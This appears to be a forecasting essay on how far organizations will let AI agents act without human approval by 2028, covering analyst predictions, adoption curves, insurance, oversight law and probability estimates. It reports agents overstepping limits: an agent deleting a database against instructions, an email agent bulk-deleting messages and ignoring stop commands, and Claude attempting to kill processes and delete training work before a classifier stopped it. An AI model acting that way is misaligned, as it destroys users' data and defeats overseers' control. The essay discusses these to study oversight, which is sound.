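No precedent covers an agent that acts against its instructions, as Replit's did when it deleted a database. Trading programs and macros followed their code, even when the code was wrong. Employees disobey, and companies still trust them with money, but one dishonest bookkeeper doesn't mean every bookkeeper is dishonest. By contrast, thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so a dangerous tendency discovered at one could give them all reason to stop at the same time. That possibility should widen the range of a forecast and raise the probability it gives to a sudden, general pause, even if the most likely outcome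 barely changes.

Other differences favor loosening. An organization can log what an agent does and revoke its access centrally, which it could rarely do with an employee's phone. Permissions that are easy to reverse are less risky to try and easier to suspend, so a forecaster should expect both more loosening and more short pauses. Many companies don't yet have this control. Only about half of Illumio's respondents could audit every action, and Sehgal points out that seeing which agents exist doesn't limit the damage that an agent with broad access can do.

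Agents can also become more reliable, whereas an ordinary USB drive was no safer in 2010 than in 2008. If models improved, builders would lift some of the limits they now set because of mistakes, which raises the forecast for both access and autonomy. A good record with one model is only partial evidence of how reliable its replacement will be, which makes that increase smaller.

Automatic checks are the best reason to expect fewer human approvals. Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and few people stay attentive through hundreds of approval requests. The case for giving agents wider access is weaker because any check misses some dangerous commands, and each miss can do more damage when the agent can reach the payroll as well as the order database.

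### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

Four of the seven earlier permissions (57%) survived. That isn't a base rate, since the four are on the list because people remember them as successes, and the other three because someone withdrew them.

Suppose that over the past 30 years security staff opposed 200 permissions, and that organizations refused 120 of them, granted 80 and later withdrew 10 of those 80. The survival rate would be 88% among the permissions granted and 35% among all 200. Anyone who picked four famous successes and three withdrawals would get 57% regardless of these totals.

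Comparing withdrawn permissions with surviving ones can suggest what makes withdrawal more likely, but it can't show how common withdrawal is. Similarly, medical researchers who compare 100 people who have a rare disease with 100 who don't can learn whether the patients were more likely to smoke, but they can't learn the disease's overall rate. Seven cases are very few for this purpose. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in 16 ways, so it is easy to find a combination that fits every case by luck. It is also hard to judge whether a permission was "narrow" without being influenced by knowing that someone removed it.

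The breach studies avoid part of this problem because researchers chose firms that had suffered a breach, whatever the firms did next. But the studies mostly cover breaches that became public, and firms may respond differently when nobody outside knows about the breach.

Organizations granted some of the lasting permissions only in part. Few firms ever relied entirely on employees' own phones, and many of the largest organizations moved only low-risk applications to the cloud. A forecaster who records both technologies as "accepted" will overestimate how far organizations went.

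Whether a permission counts as reversed can depend on how broadly someone describes it. The SEC withdrew unfiltered access to exchanges, but this only added a condition to the broader permission for clients to trade through a broker's access. Similarly, Microsoft withdrew permission to run macros from the internet, but this only added a condition to the use of macros in general. Broad permissions usually survive because organizations can remove the dangerous parts, though the people who used those parts lose a permission they had. In 2028, nearly every large company could let agents act alone while hardly any let them change a customer's bank details without approval.

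## A worked forecast to the end of 2028

A forecast of agents' autonomy at the end of 2028 has to specify which action it covers, because companies will probably trust agents to sort support tickets long before they trust them to pay suppliers. Published forecasts rarely do this. Most cover whole categories of software and come from research firms that advise the companies buying and selling it.

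### What Gartner and IDC predict

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that over half of enterprises would stop paying for "assistive intelligence" by 2028 and favor platforms that commit to finishing the work. "Assistive intelligence" here means software that drafts and advises, such as copilots. In May 2026, Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they found only after incidents in production.

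Both forecasts can come true, even though one sounds like a retreat and the other like an advance. Suppose a freight company cancels its writing assistant in 2027 and buys 20 agents that book trucks and chase invoices. One agent books the same truck twice, and after that a person has to approve its bookings. The company now counts toward both forecasts, though 19 of its agents still act alone and the demoted one does more than the writing assistant did. The forecasts could also come true at entirely different companies, since 40% and just over 50% add up to less than 100%.

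On a loose reading, the first forecast may already be true. In Sinch's survey, 74% of firms with AI agents in customer communications had shut them down or rolled them back. A stricter reading gives a lower figure. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey by RSA, which sells login security, of 2,551 leaders at organizations with at least 2,500 employees. Of those leaders, 40.7% said an agent had led to a security incident. If half of their organizations then restricted an agent, the figure would be about 20%, plus any organizations that did so after other kinds of failure.

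IDC, another research firm, also publishes predictions about agents. Most of those below come from *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (Gibson, 2026), and the 13% starting point comes from *The five layers AI-first is rewriting* (Gibson, 2026). The Global 2000 are the world's largest listed companies.

| IDC's prediction | Share | Deadline | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprises that run most of their business processes "AI-first", leaving operations and decisions to agents | 60% | 2029 | 13% |
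| Global 2000 companies that can continuously verify their agents' decisions | 70% | 2028 | 14% |
| Global 2000 vendor contracts with liability clauses for agents' actions | 75% | 2028 | Not given |
| Electric utilities that let agents do selected routine work under graduated limits | 40% | 2030 | Not given |

The first prediction is very bold. Paid cloud use among EU firms took 11 years to rise from 17.8% to 52.7%, and IDC expects a larger rise in three years. Agents may well spread faster, since a company can add one without moving its existing systems. But IDC also reports that the average enterprise had agents in only 11 production workflows by July 2026, and a large company may have hundreds of workflows. Gartner's failed 2013 prediction about personal phones shows that a real trend can stop well short of where a research firm expects.

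IDC's forecast of how much agents will do is a better argument for fewer approvals. IDC's *Agentic AI is critical infrastructure* (2026) predicts more than a billion agents by 2029, carrying out roughly 217 billion actions a day. At ten seconds per approval, approving every action would take about 75 million people working eight hours a day. Even if IDC's figure is ten times too high, companies couldn't have people approve everything.

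### Extending the trend among programmers

In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run shell commands without asking. Anthropic reported that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, or one point a week. A straight line gives:

(100 − 49.5) ÷ 1 ≈ 50 weeks

By about June 2027, every user would have such a rule. That is implausible, because some people never change a setting. Growth usually slows as the people who haven't yet adopted something become fewer and more reluctant. A *logistic curve* allows for this by making growth depend both on the share p that has adopted and on the share that hasn't:

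weekly growth = k × p × (1 − p)

When p was 0.495, growth was 0.01 a week, so k = 0.01 ÷ (0.495 × 0.505) ≈ 0.04. The time to reach a later share q is then:

weeks = [ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))] ÷ k

For 80%, this is (1.386 + 0.020) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 35 weeks, or February 2027. For 90%, it is (2.197 + 0.020) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 55 weeks, or July 2027.

This curve still assumes that everyone would eventually write such a rule. If only 70% ever would, the same starting point and growth rate give about 66% at the end of 2026, compared with 75% on the original curve. One share and one growth rate aren't enough to tell which ceiling is right.

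The measure also stopped being useful, because auto mode suspends the broad rules that made up about 48 of the 49.5 percentage points. Those rules stay in the user's settings and take effect again if the user leaves auto mode, so a count of settings files would include programmers whose commands the classifier now reviews. New users who start in auto mode have little reason to write a rule, so the share could fall while agents gain autonomy. A forecast of 80% by February 2027 could therefore turn out right or wrong without showing whether agents had more autonomy.

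IDC advises companies to report monthly on three numbers that would be harder to distort: the share of agents with write access, the share of critical workflows that require human approval, and the minutes needed to disable an agent.

### Estimating the chance of a full reversal

Organizations didn't fully reverse any of the four broad loosenings: cloud computing, personal phones, online software and workplace chatbots. A formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case will be different. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

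(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

The formula assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every reversal rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The added 1 and 2 come from that assumption. Without them, four survivals out of four would imply that a reversal is impossible.

Four cases are weak evidence even if they are a fair sample. Under the same assumption, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above 45%. These four aren't a fair sample, since they are on the list because they lasted. A case that could only have turned out one way adds no information, and with no informative cases the formula gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2) = 50%, which is just the starting assumption. Adding the three withdrawn permissions gives (3 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) ≈ 44%, but that sample is no fairer.

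The 17% also has no deadline. If it were the chance of a full reversal within ten years, spread evenly over that period, the chance by the end of 2028 would be about 4%. That is a reasonable starting point only because it agrees with the rest of the record, in which companies restricted their agents but kept using them.

### Insurance and liability

If the refund agent pays the wrong customers, the store's insurance may not cover the loss, because a policy written for hacking may not apply when nobody broke in. Rooprai and Saini (2026) reported in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policies after the summer's intrusions by models under test. The insurers have to decide whether an agent can count as an attacker and who is liable for the losses it causes.

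Other insurers are avoiding the question by excluding AI from coverage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described them preparing to do so in July. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. The market has no common standard yet, and Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, found that most policies don't mention AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

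Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) points out that a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies. Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The entire cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. The Record put the October 2026 theft from Binance at about $6.3 billion, more than 40% of that amount.

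Insurers will probably have only a modest effect on how much autonomy companies give their agents by the end of 2028, though they may eventually have a larger one. PYMNTS argues that they could end up deciding how much autonomy companies can give agents, by tying coverage to approval thresholds, monitoring and audit trails. Gartner (2026) likewise expects insurers, not regulators, to drive AI governance by 2030. But Recamara (2026), in *Why one IT consultancy thinks AI insurance stays a niche through 2028*, reports a forecast of 80% annual growth for AI-specific insurance, which would make it only about 3.2 times as large after two years. An exclusion in a policy also can't restrain a company that hasn't noticed it, and Lucas writes that most brokers' clients haven't checked for one.

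Insurers also have little evidence on which to base prices. In RSA's survey, 49% of leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. The extremely confident group may have improved its controls after an incident, or it may have been overconfident. Either way, an insurer can't set a price based on a company's confidence. It would want logs, which only about half of companies say they could produce.

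Insurers will probably charge companies more for weak controls. IDC predicts that by 2028, large companies without a "kill switch" to shut down a misbehaving agent will pay 25% more for liability insurance. For a company with a $400,000 premium, that is another $100,000 a year. The increase would be a good reason to install the switch, but probably not to give up agents that save more than $100,000 a year.

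Contracts could matter as much as insurance. A vendor that accepts liability for its agent's mistakes has a reason to set cautious defaults for every customer, but its customers then have less reason to be careful. Sellers reports that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. A large claim under such a promise could persuade a vendor to tighten its settings quickly.

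### Oversight rules and pending laws

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Its original start date was August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses like these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Both proposed dates fall within the forecast period.

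The article is unlikely to bring back approval of every action. It requires that people be able to interrupt the system, but only for certain uses of remote biometric identification must they verify each result before acting on it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) criticizes the article for not specifying the level at which oversight must operate. A person could approve 47 steps that each seem reasonable but together lead to a disaster nobody meant to authorize.

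Huang's other example is a Meta researcher who let OpenClaw sort her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her consent. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the program by hand. A company with the same problem would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective, even with a person watching. The AI Act may therefore do more to encourage working stop controls than approval prompts, though most refund agents will fall outside its high-risk rules.

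Financial supervisors can act without a new law. The SEC's market-access rule already covers a broker's orders, including any that an AI agent chooses. The OCC used its existing powers to fine Capital One for poor risk assessment, and it could do the same to a bank that gave an agent too much access. A supervisor could also require the limits that several banks already put on their agents. Supervisors are much more likely to add conditions to banks' use of agents than to ban it.

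In the United States, Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
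- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

These proposals target the companies that develop models, not the stores and banks that use them. A new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed in mid-2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028. Developers might tighten their default settings earlier to prepare for liability, which is the most plausible way for any of these proposals to affect agents' permissions by then.

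### Five questions for December 31, 2028

The probabilities below are illustrative judgments. None comes directly from a formula.

| What will be true by December 31, 2028? | Probability |
|---|---|
| **Low-risk, reversible actions:** at least 80% of organizations let an agent complete some of these without approval | 75% |
| **Production systems:** at least 40% let an agent make consequential changes to live systems without approval | 55% |
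| **Payments:** at least 25% let an agent pay a supplier $10,000 or more without approval | 15% |
| **Safety-critical work:** at least 10% of electric utilities let an AI agent operate grid equipment without an operator's approval | 5% |
| **A general pause:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI requires all business customers of an agent product to approve every consequential action for at least seven days | 20% |

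Resolving the first three questions requires a survey of at least 500 organizations with 1,000 or more employees, conducted in the second half of 2028. It must cover what these organizations permit agents to do in production, since answers about comfort or plans are poor evidence of practice. Resolving the fourth requires a similar survey of at least 100 utilities. If several surveys qualify, the largest decides the answer, and if none does, the question is void. The vendors' notices and documentation would settle the fifth question.

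About 60% of organizations probably already let agents take some low-risk actions without approval, such as labeling a support ticket or drafting an entry that staff can delete. There are too many of these actions for people to approve each one, and mistakes do little harm. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic checks would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and small teams, which extends the practice beyond programming. The forecast would fall if surveys in 2027 still put the share near 60%, or if insurers began excluding even routine actions.

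**Production systems.** The current share is about 25%, so reaching 40% would require the odds to double, from 1:3 to 2:3. On the logistic curve for Claude Code, the odds doubled every 17 weeks. With more than two years left, about a sixth of that pace would be enough. The forecast is still only slightly better than even because the current share could be as low as 15% and a single mistake can do a lot of harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its automatic check has stopped Claude from ending processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs at the company and from making deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress. This is evidence that the check works, but also that agents attempt such actions. The forecast would rise if independent tests showed a miss rate of 1% or 2% on real overreach,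 and fall if a large company that relied on such a check had a long outage.

**Payments.** Many companies require two people to approve a large payment even when they trust both of them, and they have little reason to be more lenient with an agent. Money sent to a thief may also be impossible to recover. Agents will probably be allowed to issue small refunds on their own much sooner, because a store can cap each refund and the daily total. The 15% estimate would rise if banks accepted a standard credential proving who authorized an agent's payment, or if insurers covered such payments at ordinary prices. A theft through a hijacked payment agent would lower it.

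**Safety-critical work.** Electric utilities have used conventional automation for decades, so the question counts only AI agents. IDC's forecast that 40% of utilities will give agents graduated authority by 2030 could come true without any agent controlling grid equipment, since the agents' routine work might be scheduling repairs. ExxonMobil's caution about equipment that nobody can retrieve from a well is probably a better guide. A regulator's approval of a trial on live equipment would justify a higher figure. So would several years of good results from agents that only advise operators, although those results wouldn't show how the agents behave when nobody checks their advice.

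A general pause is far more likely than a permanent withdrawal. A vendor could impose one centrally if a widely shared model turned out to have a dangerous flaw. Salesforce cut off Salesloft's main product for ten days on less evidence than that. But the intrusions of July 2026 didn't lead to one for business customers. The chance that one of these vendors imposes the requirement and still has it in place at the end of 2028 is perhaps 3%, close to the 4% from the adjusted Laplace estimate. A break-in by a widely sold agent with its normal safeguards on would be the strongest reason to raise both figures. A 2027 with no reported intrusions should lower them only a little, because nobody noticed several of the 2026 intrusions until developers searched their own records.
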